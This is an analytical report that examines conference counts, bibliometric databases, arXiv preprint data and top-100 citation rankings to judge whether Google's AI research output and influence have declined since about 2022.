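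An independent ranking of institutions at the same conference, based on full counting, circulated widely in the spring of 2026. Its compiler, Lopushanskyy, also made a second ranking that credited only the first author's institution, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua came first in both, with 174 papers in the second, followed by Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The rise of Chinese universities is therefore not only due to co-authoring papers led by other institutions.

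Full counting can also inflate companies' totals for another reason. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 through OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's peer review. It counted every active affiliation on each paper, including both jobs of an author who works for a university and a company, and noted that such authors are becoming more common. A professor who takes a part-time job at Google can therefore add to Google's total without writing any more papers. This would make a fall in Google's count harder to see.

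### The falling share of industry papers

The largest study of these conferences covers companies in general. Coakley and colleagues collected 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They mainly studied reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers can repeat an experiment and reach the same conclusion. They also recorded whether each paper had at least one author from industry.

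The number of papers rose tenfold over the period, and it grew fastest at the three conferences where Google's work is easiest to track.

| Conference | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NeurIPS | 411 | 1,009 | 2,334 | 4,035 |
| ICML | 310 | 621 | 1,183 | 2,610 |
| ICLR | 38 | 337 | 859 | 2,260 |
| AAAI | 447 | 935 | 1,654 | 2,331 |
| IJCAI | not held | 718 | 586 | 790 |
| Total | 1,206 | 3,620 | 6,616 | 12,026 |

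The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify affiliations from the full text of 56,800 papers. They then checked its results against their own labels for a random sample of 160 papers. The model classified the affiliation correctly for 95.6% of them. Its error rates imply that 68 of the 160 papers had an industry author and that the model labelled 71 that way, so it slightly overstated industry's presence. An error of that size would not create a downward trend unless it changed over time.

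Companies contributed to 68 of the 160 sampled papers, or 42.5%. Because the sample is small, the true share for the whole period could be anywhere from about 35% to 50%. At 42.5%, companies would have contributed to about 24,000 of the 56,800 papers.

Coakley and colleagues found that industry's share of the empirical papers, which make up 92% of the total, was higher in 2024 than in 2014 but had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that as AI research became more profitable, companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to real applications. They write that the work companies still send to conferences may be "essentially academic research", done by people with academic backgrounds and habits.

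As evidence, they cite how well industry papers document their experiments. Until 2017, academic papers usually did better on measures such as sharing code and describing hardware. From 2018, industry papers did better more often. If companies now publish only what no longer gives them an advantage, they have less reason to hold back code.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Industry papers began to do better in 2018, at the start of the peak and before companies began to withdraw. The difference over the whole period was also small. In 378 comparisons, industry papers came out ahead 200 times and academic papers 177 times, with one tie. The researchers found this result consistent with chance.

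A larger problem with the claim that industry publishes less is that the study measured a fall in industry's share of papers, but in places it says the number of industry papers declined. The total number of papers grew by 82% between 2021 and 2024, so the number from industry would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than 45% over those three years.

Suppose companies had authors on 50% of the papers in 2021 and 40% in 2024. Their share would have fallen by a fifth, but the number of industry papers would have risen from about 3,300 to about 4,800. The number would have fallen only if the 2024 share were below 27.5%. For the number to have fallen since 2018, the share would have had to drop by 70%. The number may have fallen, but the study gives no good reason to think it did.

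The study also doesn't separate Google from other companies. A paper with one author from a Chinese internet company counts as an industry paper, and so does a paper with one author from Google DeepMind. The number of Google papers could have fallen while the number from other companies rose, or the reverse.

### What the conferences show about claims 1 and 2

Claim 1 was that Google publishes fewer papers in total. The conference data rule out a collapse, since Google announced more than 400 papers across NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, which were held within about seven months. A moderate fall is still possible. The NeurIPS figures are consistent with a count 30% below the 2020 level, and the authorship figures with a fall of about a quarter since 2023, but both could also be consistent with no fall. A single company-wide count of Google's published papers from 2018 onwards, all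 of which are public, could largely settle the question.

Claim 2, that Google publishes less relative to the field, is correct for NeurIPS and ICML. The decline at NeurIPS probably began before the reported restrictions could have had much effect. Google's share of authorships fell from 8.9% in 2019 to between 6.0% and 7.8% in 2023. It then fell faster, by at least 37% in the next two years. The faster decline fits the press reports, but the conference was also growing faster. Authorships in the top eight countries more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the previous doubling took almost four years.

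The other version of claim 2 compares Google's output with the size of its staff. Zeki Data estimates that Google DeepMind's headcount has grown by about 27% a year, which implies a 61% increase between 2023 and 2025. Google's authorships at NeurIPS rose by at most 36% over the same period, assuming the 2025 figure misses as many DeepMind authors as possible and the 2023 figure misses none. This suggests that conference papers have not kept pace with hiring, though the comparison is rough because the authorships cover all of Google, while the headcount covers only DeepMind and includes engineers.

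## Did the total number of Google papers fall in databases and on arXiv?

Google may have published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, but the size of any fall is uncertain. The main study that covers Google in both years also finds declines at universities, which had no commercial reason to publish less, so part of the drop probably comes from the database. Other totals either stop before the reported restrictions or cover so many years that a recent fall would hardly change them.

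Conferences capture only part of Google's work, so totals are also worth examining. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI articles by country, university and company. Its 2024 profile, *Alphabet (including Google)*, lists 9,420 AI articles from Google's parent company between 2013 and 2023. Only 4,194 (45%) appeared at the meetings ETO treats as top conferences. The true share is somewhat higher because ETO's list of thirteen conferences leaves out ICLR.

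### Google's output before ChatGPT

The clearest yearly figures from before ChatGPT come from Google's own online records. *What Can Slow Down the GOOG?* (Arnold, 2021) quotes them from an October 2021 news article: 925 pieces of AI research in 2019, 962 in 2020 and 618 so far in 2021. If 618 was the total on 20 October, the 293rd day of the year, the same pace would have produced about 770 by the end of December (618 × 365/293), 20% fewer than in 2020.

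The projection is rough. The journalists may have counted the papers some time before they published. If they counted on 30 September, the projected total for the year would be about 830, 14% below 2020. Papers also come out unevenly, partly because NeurIPS meets in December. Google had 169 papers there in 2020, by Ivanov's count. If it listed another 169 in December 2021 and everything else continued at the usual pace, the total would have been about 940, only 2% below 2020. Google's staff may also add papers to the website months late, in which case a count for the current year would always be too low.

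The researchers quoted at the time blamed Google's lawyers. According to The Next Web (2021), one told Business Insider that lawyers with little knowledge of the technology read papers "like English undergrads reading a poem" and crossed out references to fairness and bias. The Next Web concluded that Google was suppressing work that made it look bad, not protecting secrets. If output did fall in 2021, it fell a year before ChatGPT came out, for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and 2021 would be a misleading baseline for later years.

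ETO's data don't fit well with a large dip. Its profile puts growth in Alphabet's AI research at 20.8% for 2018 to 2021, which ETO's *Documentation* defines as the average yearly increase over three years. If output rose 4% in 2020, as Google's own records show, and then fell 20% in 2021, it would have had to rise 78% in 2019 to reach that average. It is more likely that the 2021 fall was small, or that ETO's data include many papers that Google's website didn't.

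*The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) found that the rate of AI publication at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft stayed roughly constant from 2013 to 2019, while their job postings for researchers with machine-learning skills increased. If those postings led to hires, papers per researcher were already falling before anyone reported restrictions at Google. A similar fall after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of a new policy.

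*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), from the research group Epoch, covers an even longer period. It uses AI publications from OpenAlex, including preprints, dated from January 2010 to 1 June 2023. Epoch started with 25 companies and dropped two that were included only because of a single outlier, which left 66,175 publications. Google and Microsoft had the most, even though Google's count excluded DeepMind. Epoch counted DeepMind separately because it had long operated with considerable independence.

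Epoch's data end less than two months after DeepMind and Google Brain merged, too early for the reported changes to have had much effect. OpenAlex also had gaps before the problems of 2024 and 2025. Cottier and colleagues found so few OpenAI papers there that they identified another 82 by hand.

Google could answer this question by publishing yearly totals of its papers, but its public reports don't give them. The company has reviewed its research every year since 2016, according to Google Research's *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021*. *Google Research 2025* (Matias, 2025) describes dozens of projects, from quantum computing to flood forecasts, but doesn't count the papers. On its publications page, Google Research says only that the company publishes "hundreds of research papers each year", which would still be true if the total fell from 900 to 300.

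Google Research also writes on that page that its submissions are often stronger because researchers have tested the ideas in real products before publication. Some papers would therefore have followed products even without the 2023 policy of putting products first.

### Why ETO's totals disagree

An earlier edition of ETO's Research Almanac, a dashboard of research trends, lists 7,356 Google AI articles for 2017 to 2022, or about 1,230 a year. The current edition lists 4,575 for 2019 to 2024, or about 760 a year. Taken at face value, these counts show that Google's average yearly output was 38% lower in the later period.

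The two totals can't both be right. Both include 2019 to 2022, so the difference between them comes only from the other years. If both were right, Google would have published 2,781 more articles in 2017 and 2018 than in 2023 and 2024. Suppose it published 500 a year in 2023 and 2024. Its output would then have fallen from about 1,890 a year in 2017 and 2018 to about 890 a year from 2019 to 2022, but ETO's own profile shows output growing at the end of the 2010s.

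A change in the database is the better explanation. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition uses better data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. The affiliation data could change which articles are attributed to Google, and the classification could change which ones count as AI. The revision affected companies differently. Microsoft's total fell by 25% between the two editions, while that of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, rose by 3%.

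Alphabet's total rose, however, in ETO's separate tracker of companies, the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*. It went from 9,420 articles in the 2024 profile to 11,213 in the version updated that December. Alphabet averaged about 860 articles a year in the earlier version, so one more year of papers could account for only part of the extra 1,793. Most of the increase must come from papers that ETO had not previously linked to Alphabet or classified as AI.

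ETO's company data would be more useful as a yearly series. ETO uses full counting and credits most subsidiaries' papers to their parent, so the DeepMind merger should have little effect on the counts. It also released yearly counts for each company and marked the years it considered incomplete. A series from one version of the dataset would avoid the contradiction between the two editions of the Almanac. But ETO last updated the dataset in October 2025 and archived it in May 2026, so it will never provide good coverage of the period after the embargo reports. The dataset also relies on authors' stated affiliations and would miss papers whose affiliations are absent from the underlying data.

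*Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, a ranking on the writer Dror Poleg's personal website, counts OpenAlex articles from 2021 to 2025. It gives each company one credit per article, including articles from its subsidiaries. Alphabet and Microsoft lead, though several Chinese companies are catching up quickly. Google therefore remained one of the largest corporate publishers of AI research over those five years as a whole.

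A five-year total can hide a large recent fall. If a company published 1,000 articles a year from 2021 to 2023 and 600 a year in 2024 and 2025, its total would be 4,200. That is only 16% below the 5,000 it would have published without the fall, even though its yearly output fell by 40%. The company would keep its place in the ranking unless its rivals were very close behind.

### The decline found by Strauss and colleagues

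The most direct evidence of a fall comes from a study of generative-AI research by Strauss and colleagues, most of whom work at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. They collected 9,439 papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

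The study's "Google DeepMind" figure combines papers from Google and DeepMind, which avoids the problem of comparing the laboratory before and after the merger. Under fractional counting, Google had 969 papers over the whole period, more than any other institution in the study. Carnegie Mellon was second with 878, and Microsoft had 369.

The researchers see "some evidence of a broad-based decline" in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, and describe it as "particularly steep" for Google DeepMind. Leaving Meta aside, Google's fall was the largest in both number of papers and percentage terms. Their chart of yearly figures uses a different vertical scale for each institution, and they don't give a percentage for the fall. They suggest two causes, the secrecy described by the Financial Times and DeepMind's shift from pure research towards the Gemini product.

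The chart ends with 2024, so it shows only one year of decline. A new embargo would cause a one-year dip, and distinguishing that from a lasting fall would require comparable figures for 2025 and 2026.

The study's headline total of 9,439 papers may also count some papers twice. It is the sum of two categories in the dataset summary: 8,261 papers listed as "all generative AI" and 1,178 listed as research on safety and reliability. If the first category includes the safety papers, as its name suggests, the total counts them twice. The study adds its fractional counts the same way: 3,140 and 438 papers make 3,578 for the universities, and 1,272 and 255 make 1,527 for the companies.

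The first explanation is more likely, since the researchers write that they drew the safety papers from the 9,439. If they counted the safety papers twice, the real total is 8,261. Double counting would distort the trend only if the share of safety papers changed from year to year. It could not by itself create a steep fall, because these papers make up only an eighth of the total.

Meta's result is more worrying because Strauss and colleagues found only 64 papers from the company in more than five years, far fewer than one would expect from ETO's count of its AI articles.

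| Company | ETO: AI articles, 2019–2024, full counting | Strauss and colleagues: generative-AI papers, January 2020–March 2025, fractional counting | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 4,575 | 969 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 4,641 | 369 | 8% |
| Meta | 1,746 | 64 | 4% |

The second count should be much lower than the first, because it covers only generative AI and gives partial credit for shared papers. But the ratio between the two counts shouldn't vary this much across companies unless Google specialised far more heavily in generative AI. Meta would have had about 370 papers in the second count if its ratio had matched Google's, and about 140 if it had matched Microsoft's.

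Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate corporate research because they did not collect papers from Meta's website. They didn't collect them from Google's either, so this can't fully explain the difference. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and OpenAlex may have failed to match many of the company's papers to the identifier that the researchers searched for. If so, it may have made a similar but smaller error with another company's name.

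### Did Google fall more than the others?

Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also had notable declines. It is unlikely that all four wrote fewer papers on generative AI in 2024, when the subject was growing quickly. Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon both had more authorships at NeurIPS that year than in 2023. The conference covers all of machine learning, but language models were a growing part of it.

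Missing affiliations are the most likely common cause, since Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3% of AI publications from 2024 to any country in OpenAlex. Late records may also have contributed, because Strauss and colleagues released the study in April 2025, so the database had less time to add papers from late 2024 than papers from 2023.

Comparing Google with a comparison group can show how much of a decline is specific to Google. Suppose Google's count falls from 200 papers to 120, a drop of 40%, while the comparison group's count falls from 500 to 400, a drop of 20%. Subtracting the second percentage from the first leaves a drop of 20 percentage points that is specific to Google.

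Dividing is more accurate, because missing affiliations remove a proportion of each institution's papers from the count. If the comparison group published 500 papers in both years, the database recorded only 80% of them in the second. If it also recorded 80% of Google's, Google published 150 papers that year (120 ÷ 0.8), down 25% from 200.

The answer depends on how the comparison group's number of papers changed and whether the database's coverage fell by the same proportion for everyone. The table uses the same hypothetical counts throughout and assumes the database included every paper in the first year.

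| Hypothetical case | Share of the group's papers found in the second year | Share of Google's papers found in the second year | Google's real output | Real change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The group's output was constant, with equal losses | 80% | 80% | 200 → 150 | −25% |
| The group's output grew by 10%, with equal losses | 73% | 73% | 200 → 165 | −17.5% |
| The group's output was constant, but Google lost more | 80% | 60% | 200 → 200 | 0% |

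In the second case, the group really published 550 papers, so the database must have missed more of them than it seemed to, and Google's real output fell by less. In both of the first two cases, Google fell by 25% relative to the group. So if the database misses the same share of Google's papers as of its peers' papers, the comparison can measure Google's performance against its peers, as claim 2 requires. It can test claim 1, that Google published fewer papers in total, only if the analyst also knows how many papers the peers really published.

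In the third case, the whole decline comes from the database, so the method fails completely. This is possible because the 2023 merger gave hundreds of researchers a new affiliation, "Google DeepMind", while none of the universities changed its name. If OpenAlex's software was slow to recognise the new label, it would have missed more papers from Google than from the universities at the time of the reported restrictions.

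The choice of comparison group can also bias the result. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington stand out because their output fell, so a group of only these four exaggerates the common loss. The researchers did not include Stanford, MIT or New York University among the notable declines. Suppose all seven institutions were the same size, and output fell by 20% at the first four but did not change at the other three. The whole group's output would then have fallen by 11%, and Google's fall relative to the group would be 32%, instead of 25% relative to the four alone.

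Microsoft is a questionable comparison for a different reason. It competes with Google and may have become more guarded about publishing at the same time. If so, subtracting its decline from Google's removes part of the effect being measured and makes Google's decline look too small. The universities are a better comparison in this respect, but they publish more in medical and other journals, where the loss of affiliations has been severe.

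Conference data provide a partial check because they don't depend on OpenAlex. In Paper Copilot's count of NeurIPS authorships, Google's total fell 13% or 14% relative to Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon between 2023 and 2024, but rose 7% relative to MIT. These figures cover only one conference and may leave out some DeepMind authors, but they don't suggest a steep fall specific to Google.

A more direct check would be to take papers known to be Google's, such as those on Google Research's list for NeurIPS 2024, and count how many have a Google affiliation in the version of OpenAlex that Strauss and colleagues used. Repeating this with Google DeepMind's papers from 2023 would show whether the share with missing affiliations had grown. Until someone does this, the study is evidence that Google's output fell, but it is poor evidence of how much.

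### What arXiv can add

Preprints avoid some of these problems. arXiv records the day a paper first became public, and it includes papers that conferences rejected or never received. A complete count of Google's preprints would therefore be a good test of claim 1, but an analyst would first have to identify the authors' employers.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) did this for papers from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's artificial intelligence category (cs.AI). Their software first looked up each paper in OpenAlex. If the paper wasn't there, the software extracted the authors' affiliations and email addresses from arXiv's web version of the text. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to sort the institutions into academic and industrial ones. If this produced no institution for a paper, they ran the model again on the email addresses, since an address ending in google.com usually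 identifies the employer.

The researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that the email step raised the model's accuracy from 87% to 93%. But that step runs only when the first attempt finds nothing, so it would not recover a missed Google author on a paper where the model had already found a university. This could matter a lot for a study of one company, because Google often publishes with universities, and each joint paper would look purely academic if the software missed the Google author.

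Their yearly totals show how quickly the field grew. In the table below, a paper counts as having an industry author if the model classified its affiliations as only companies or a mix of companies and universities.

| Year | Preprints in cs.AI | Papers with an industry author | Papers with no known affiliation | Industry's share of papers with a known affiliation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 3,257 | 4,021 | 38% |
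| 2022 | 14,805 | 4,008 | 4,438 | 39% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 5,842 | 6,221 | 37% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 8,314 | 9,720 | 36% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 10,035 | 16,462 | 35% |

The number of papers with an industry author rose every year and tripled in four years. By this measure, companies as a whole kept publishing research, though their share fell slightly. The growth in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the broad-based decline that Strauss and colleagues found. Papers from universities alone rose by 54% that year, from 9,784 to 15,027.

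Even the small decline in industry's share may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of the unknown papers from each year and found that most were purely academic. For 2025, 38% of the sample had an industry author. Applying that percentage to all 16,462 unknown papers would add about 6,300 to the industry total and raise industry's share of all papers to about 36%. The same adjustment for 2021 gives about 35%. The adjusted figures show no decline, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

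The published figures don't separate Google from other companies, so growth at thousands of smaller firms and Chinese competitors could hide a fall at Google. But the software records the name of each institution it finds, so counting Google's papers would take only modest extra work. An analyst would still have to combine Google's various names and check a sample of the unknown papers for Google authors.

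Authors choose which arXiv categories to list a paper under, and many papers on neural networks go mainly to machine learning, computer vision or computational linguistics. If Google's researchers became more or less likely to add the cs.AI label, their cs.AI count would change even if their output stayed the same. Searching all the relevant categories and removing duplicates would avoid this.

arXiv's cs.AI category had 3.6 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, so a company that doubled its output would still have seen its share fall by 44%. Some of the recent growth may have little to do with new research. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions in all fields had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", which arXiv linked to AI. If other people use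 AI to produce many slight papers and Google's researchers don't, Google's share will fall even if its contribution to knowledge doesn't.

In response, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026 and described the cap as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

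The cap should have little effect on Google's yearly count. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can split the submissions. At two papers a month, 42 people could post 1,000 papers in a year, and Google has far more researchers than that. The cap could delay some papers by a month or two, especially after conference deadlines, when one researcher may have several ready at once. A few papers finished in late 2026 may therefore carry a 2027 date, and in a yearly count they would look the same as papers Google had chosen to hold back.

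## Did Google lose its place among the most cited AI papers?

Two organisations have ranked the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 and 2023, and both found that Google had less than half as many in 2023 as in 2022. Google fell from first place to third in one ranking and kept first place in the other, though it is now tied with a university. This is the sharpest decline in any of the publication data, and it supports claim 3, that Google has become less influential. It is harder to tell how much of the decline Google itself caused, because a company also loses places when its rivals do better.

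### How a top-100 list works

To make such a list, an analyst collects the AI papers from one year, sorts them by citations and keeps the first 100. Under full counting, every organisation on a paper gets one point, so the points add up to more than 100.

A top-100 list is a better test of claim 3 than an annual total because it includes only papers that many other researchers cited, while the total counts every paper equally. The list is also far more sensitive to the loss of a single important paper. If Google publishes 1,000 papers in a year and eight of them reach the top 100, losing one of those eight would reduce its annual total by 0.1% but its top-100 count by 12.5%.

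| | Google's annual total | Google's papers in the top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google publishes everything | 1,000 | 8 |
| Google withholds one of the eight | 999 (−0.1%) | 7 (−12.5%) |
| Google withholds 50 little-cited papers | 950 (−5%) | 8 (no change) |

When one of Google's eight papers disappears from the top 100, the paper in 101st place moves up. If that paper comes from a rival that also had eight, the rival now leads nine to seven. If it is another Google paper, Google still has eight, and the count doesn't show the loss.

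Such small counts also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their size. An organisation that averages eight top papers a year could easily have five one year and eleven the next (√8 ≈ 2.8), so only large changes are good evidence of a real shift.

### Zeta Alpha's lists for 2020 to 2023

The series that starts earlier comes from Zeta Alpha, which sells AI search tools to businesses, according to Analytics Drift's *Top 3 Most Cited AI Papers of 2023*. The rankings advertise its product, but the company has no obvious reason to rank Google too low.

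According to *Must read* (Zavrel, 2023), Zeta Alpha gathered highly cited papers from its own platform and from Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research, then ranked them by Google Scholar citations. It usually dated a paper by its first preprint. A language model extracted the authors' affiliations, and staff checked them by hand.

Zeta Alpha listed DeepMind separately from Google until the 2023 merger. The full lists for 2021 (sergicastellasape, 2023) and 2022, both posted by sergicastellasape on the code-sharing site GitHub, make it possible to count Google and DeepMind papers together. The lists contain 101 and 104 papers respectively, slightly over their intended length.

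| Year | Google without DeepMind | DeepMind | Google as a whole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | about 28 (estimate) | at least 1 | – |
| 2021 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| 2022 | 24 | 12 | 34 |
| 2023 | – | – | 10 |

The company-wide figure for 2022 is 34, not 36, because two papers had authors from both Google and DeepMind. The counts are not exact. The 2021 list credits Perceiver, a DeepMind paper, to OpenAI, so DeepMind's 2021 count should be seven. Zeta Alpha also added papers to the 2022 list after publishing it. Meta's Yann LeCun, quoted in Alibaba Cloud's *统计了近三年引用量最高的 100 篇论文,我们发现……*, put Google's original count at 22.

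The number of DeepMind papers on the most-cited list doubled in 2022, which Zavrel called a "stellar year". DeepMind's database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold came first, with 1,372 citations. The list also included Chinchilla, which DeepMind's ethics board had hesitated to publish, and AlphaCode, which writes computer programs. The company did this even though it was not among the 20 organisations that published the most papers between 2020 and 2022.

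A year later, *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024) ranked Microsoft first for 2023 with 13 papers, followed by Stanford University with 11 and Google and Carnegie Mellon with 10 each. Meta had only eight, but they included the three most cited: the papers introducing the language models LLaMA and Llama 2, and Segment Anything, which introduced a model for picking out objects in images. Google had none of the top ten, whereas Google and DeepMind together had written three of the top five in 2020.

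Parisot and Zavrel report that Google's count fell by 59%, apparently from its average for the previous three years. A 59% fall to 10 papers implies an average of about 24, or 73 over three years. Subtracting the 21 papers from 2021 and the 24 from 2022 leaves about 28, the table's estimate for 2020. The average must exclude DeepMind, because Google and DeepMind together had 61 papers in 2021 and 2022, which would leave an implausible 12 for 2020.

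The 59% figure therefore seems to compare the merged company with Google before DeepMind joined it. Google as a whole went from 34 papers in 2022 to 10 in 2023, a fall of 71%. This assumes that the 10 include DeepMind's papers, as Parisot and Zavrel's remarks about the merger suggest. If they don't, DeepMind had at most four, because it isn't among the ten leading organisations, and the company as a whole had at most 14.

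Parisot and Zavrel also write that DeepMind had six papers in 2022, but the list for that year has 12. They may have used the 2021 figure by mistake. Zavrel had reported that DeepMind accounted for 69% of Britain's total in 2022, which fits the higher number. The list has 17 papers with a British affiliation, including DeepMind's 12. Without one paper that Zeta Alpha added later, DeepMind has 11 of 16, or 69%.

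Zeta Alpha appears not to have published a list for 2024 or 2025, so its series ends in the first year of the decline.

### Stanford HAI's lists for 2021 to 2024

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI extends its series by one year and credits Google with 15 of the 100 most cited AI papers published in 2021, 20 of those from 2022, 8 from 2023 and 7 from 2024. Google had twice as many papers as any other institution on the chart in 2022. It tied for first place with Tsinghua University in 2023 and with Stanford University in 2024.

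Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the same figures for Google from 2021 to 2023. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Stanford HAI most likely reused its earlier lists with few changes. Citations keep accumulating, so a new list compiled a year later would probably differ a little.

In both series, Google peaked in 2022 and lost more than half of its places in 2023, but the series differ on who overtook it.

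| Organisation | Papers in Zeta Alpha's top 100 for 2023 | Papers in Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 13 | 6 |
| Stanford University | 11 | at most 4 |
| Google | 10 | 8 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 10 | 6 |
| Meta | 8 | 4 |
| Tsinghua | at most 4 | 8 |

One reason is that Stanford HAI ranks papers mainly by their citations in OpenAlex. Google Scholar generally combines a preprint and its published version into one entry, while OpenAlex often lists them separately. If the cut-off were 700 citations, a paper with 600 citations to its preprint and 500 to its conference version could miss the list, even though it would have 1,100 in Google Scholar. Stanford HAI also used Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for its 2025 lists, which may have corrected some of these cases.

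Stanford HAI also limits its AI data to papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. This could exclude some of DeepMind's best-known work. The 2021 AlphaFold paper is listed under "Protein Structure and Dynamics" in an OpenAlex record reproduced in *openalex scraper*, a dataset on Hugging Face. But the filter explains little of the gap in 2022, when Zeta Alpha's list had 34 papers from Google as a whole and Stanford HAI's had 20. Without DeepMind's two protein papers and one on controlling nuclear fusion, Zeta Alpha's list would still have 31 Google papers.

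The treatment of DeepMind could explain more of the difference between the two counts. Stanford HAI says it counts DeepMind's AI models under Google, but doesn't say whether it does the same for papers. Its figures are much closer to Zeta Alpha's for Google without DeepMind (15 against 21 in 2021, and 20 against 24 in 2022) than to those for the two combined. If Stanford HAI counted the laboratories' papers separately before the merger, its series understates the company's fall.

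Finally, the two organisations counted citations at different times. Zeta Alpha compiled its 2022 list in early March 2023, when some of the papers were a few months old and 36 citations were enough to make the list. Stanford HAI published its list for the same year in 2025. Papers from famous laboratories tend to get noticed quickly, so some of Google's may have fallen in the ranking between the two lists.

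### Citation lag

A top-100 list avoids most of the effect of citation lag because it ranks each paper only against others from the same year. The lag still matters if some organisations' papers gain citations faster than others'.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that AI papers receive the most citations two years after publication. Company-funded papers received a larger share of their citations in the first year than unfunded papers did, so a list compiled early may overstate companies' share of the most cited papers. This may have inflated Google's count in Zeta Alpha's 2022 list, in which case the real fall may be smaller than 71%. The same bias should have raised Google's count in Stanford HAI's list for 2024, the newest list, yet Google had only seven papers there.

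Papers from the same year can also differ in age by almost 12 months. Zeta Alpha collected the citations for its 2023 list on 20 September 2024. By then, LLaMA, released in February 2023, had been public for about 19 months, and Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, released that December, for about nine. A paper delayed from spring to autumn would therefore rank lower, even if it were just as useful to other researchers.

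Zeta Alpha's dating rule also affects which papers make its lists. A reader of the 2022 list on GitHub complained that it left out their paper on MetaFormer, an image-recognition design, although it had 152 citations, more than most of the papers listed. But the preprint came out in November 2021, so under the rule the paper belonged to the 2021 list, where the lowest entry had 191 citations.

Recent rankings can change quickly. *NLLG Quarterly arXiv Report 09/24* (Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues, 2024) ranked the 40 most cited AI papers published between January 2023 and September 2024, and 45% of them had not been on the list eight months earlier. Some were too new to have qualified for the earlier list, so the 45% figure exaggerates how much the order of the older papers changed. Even so, Google's count of seven papers for 2024 could become five or nine as citations build up.

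### How much depends on a few papers

Total citations are a worse measure of influence than a top-100 count, because a single paper can make up much of the total. Science|Business' *Google’s DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024) reports that AI papers led by DeepMind and published between 2020 and 2024 had 15,213 citations in Web of Science, more than the next seven European institutions combined. Most of DeepMind's lead came from the 2021 AlphaFold paper.

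The total can't show whether DeepMind's influence declined after 2022, because DeepMind might still have led that ranking in 2024 even if it had stopped publishing in 2022. Web of Science's focus on journals also favours DeepMind, whose most famous paper appeared in *Nature*.

A top-100 list limits this effect because AlphaFold counts once however often researchers cite it. But it also hides large differences between papers. In Zeta Alpha's 2023 list, LLaMA had 8,534 citations and the tenth-place paper had 2,263, yet each counts once. Meta ranked fifth that year by number of papers, which hardly reflects the success of its three leading papers.

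Because the counts are small, chance could account for part of Google's fall from 20 top papers in 2022 to 8 in 2023. If each of those 28 papers in Stanford HAI's lists had been equally likely to fall in either year, the probability of eight or fewer in 2023 would be a little under 2%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But 2022 was Google's best year, which makes any later fall look more striking. The same calculation for 2021 and 2023, with 15 and 8 papers, gives a probability of about 10%.

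The change from eight to seven in Stanford HAI's lists between 2023 and 2024 is too small to be meaningful by itself. Zeta Alpha's company-wide numbers are larger, and their fall from 34 to 10 is much too big to be due to chance.

### Open models and a larger field

Researchers who use a model in an experiment normally cite the paper that introduced it, so a company that lets people download its models can collect thousands of citations from users who take little from the paper itself. Meta's three leading papers of 2023 all came with downloadable models. SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything, and CogVideoX, which generates videos from text, also came with downloadable models. They are the top two papers from ICLR 2025 in Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR Papers (2026-03 Version)* (2026).

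Stanford HAI reports that Google and Meta used to be the main developers of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, but now account for a relatively small share of downloads. If Google publishes a paper without releasing the model, the paper still counts toward its annual total, but other researchers have less reason to cite it.

A paper about a closed model can also be widely cited. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was the fourth most cited paper of 2023 in Zeta Alpha's list, although OpenAI did not release the model for download and withheld most details of how it worked. Researchers cited the report because many of them used or studied GPT-4. Microsoft's most cited paper that year was a study of GPT-4. A paper can therefore rank high because it covers a popular product, even one made by another company.

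The subject of the top papers also changed. Language models were the topic of 83% of Zeta Alpha's top papers for 2023. Many of Google's successes in 2021 were computer vision papers, such as EfficientNetV2, on classifying images, and ViViT, on classifying videos. Google could have kept up its vision research in 2023 and still lost places, because most of the top papers were now about language models.

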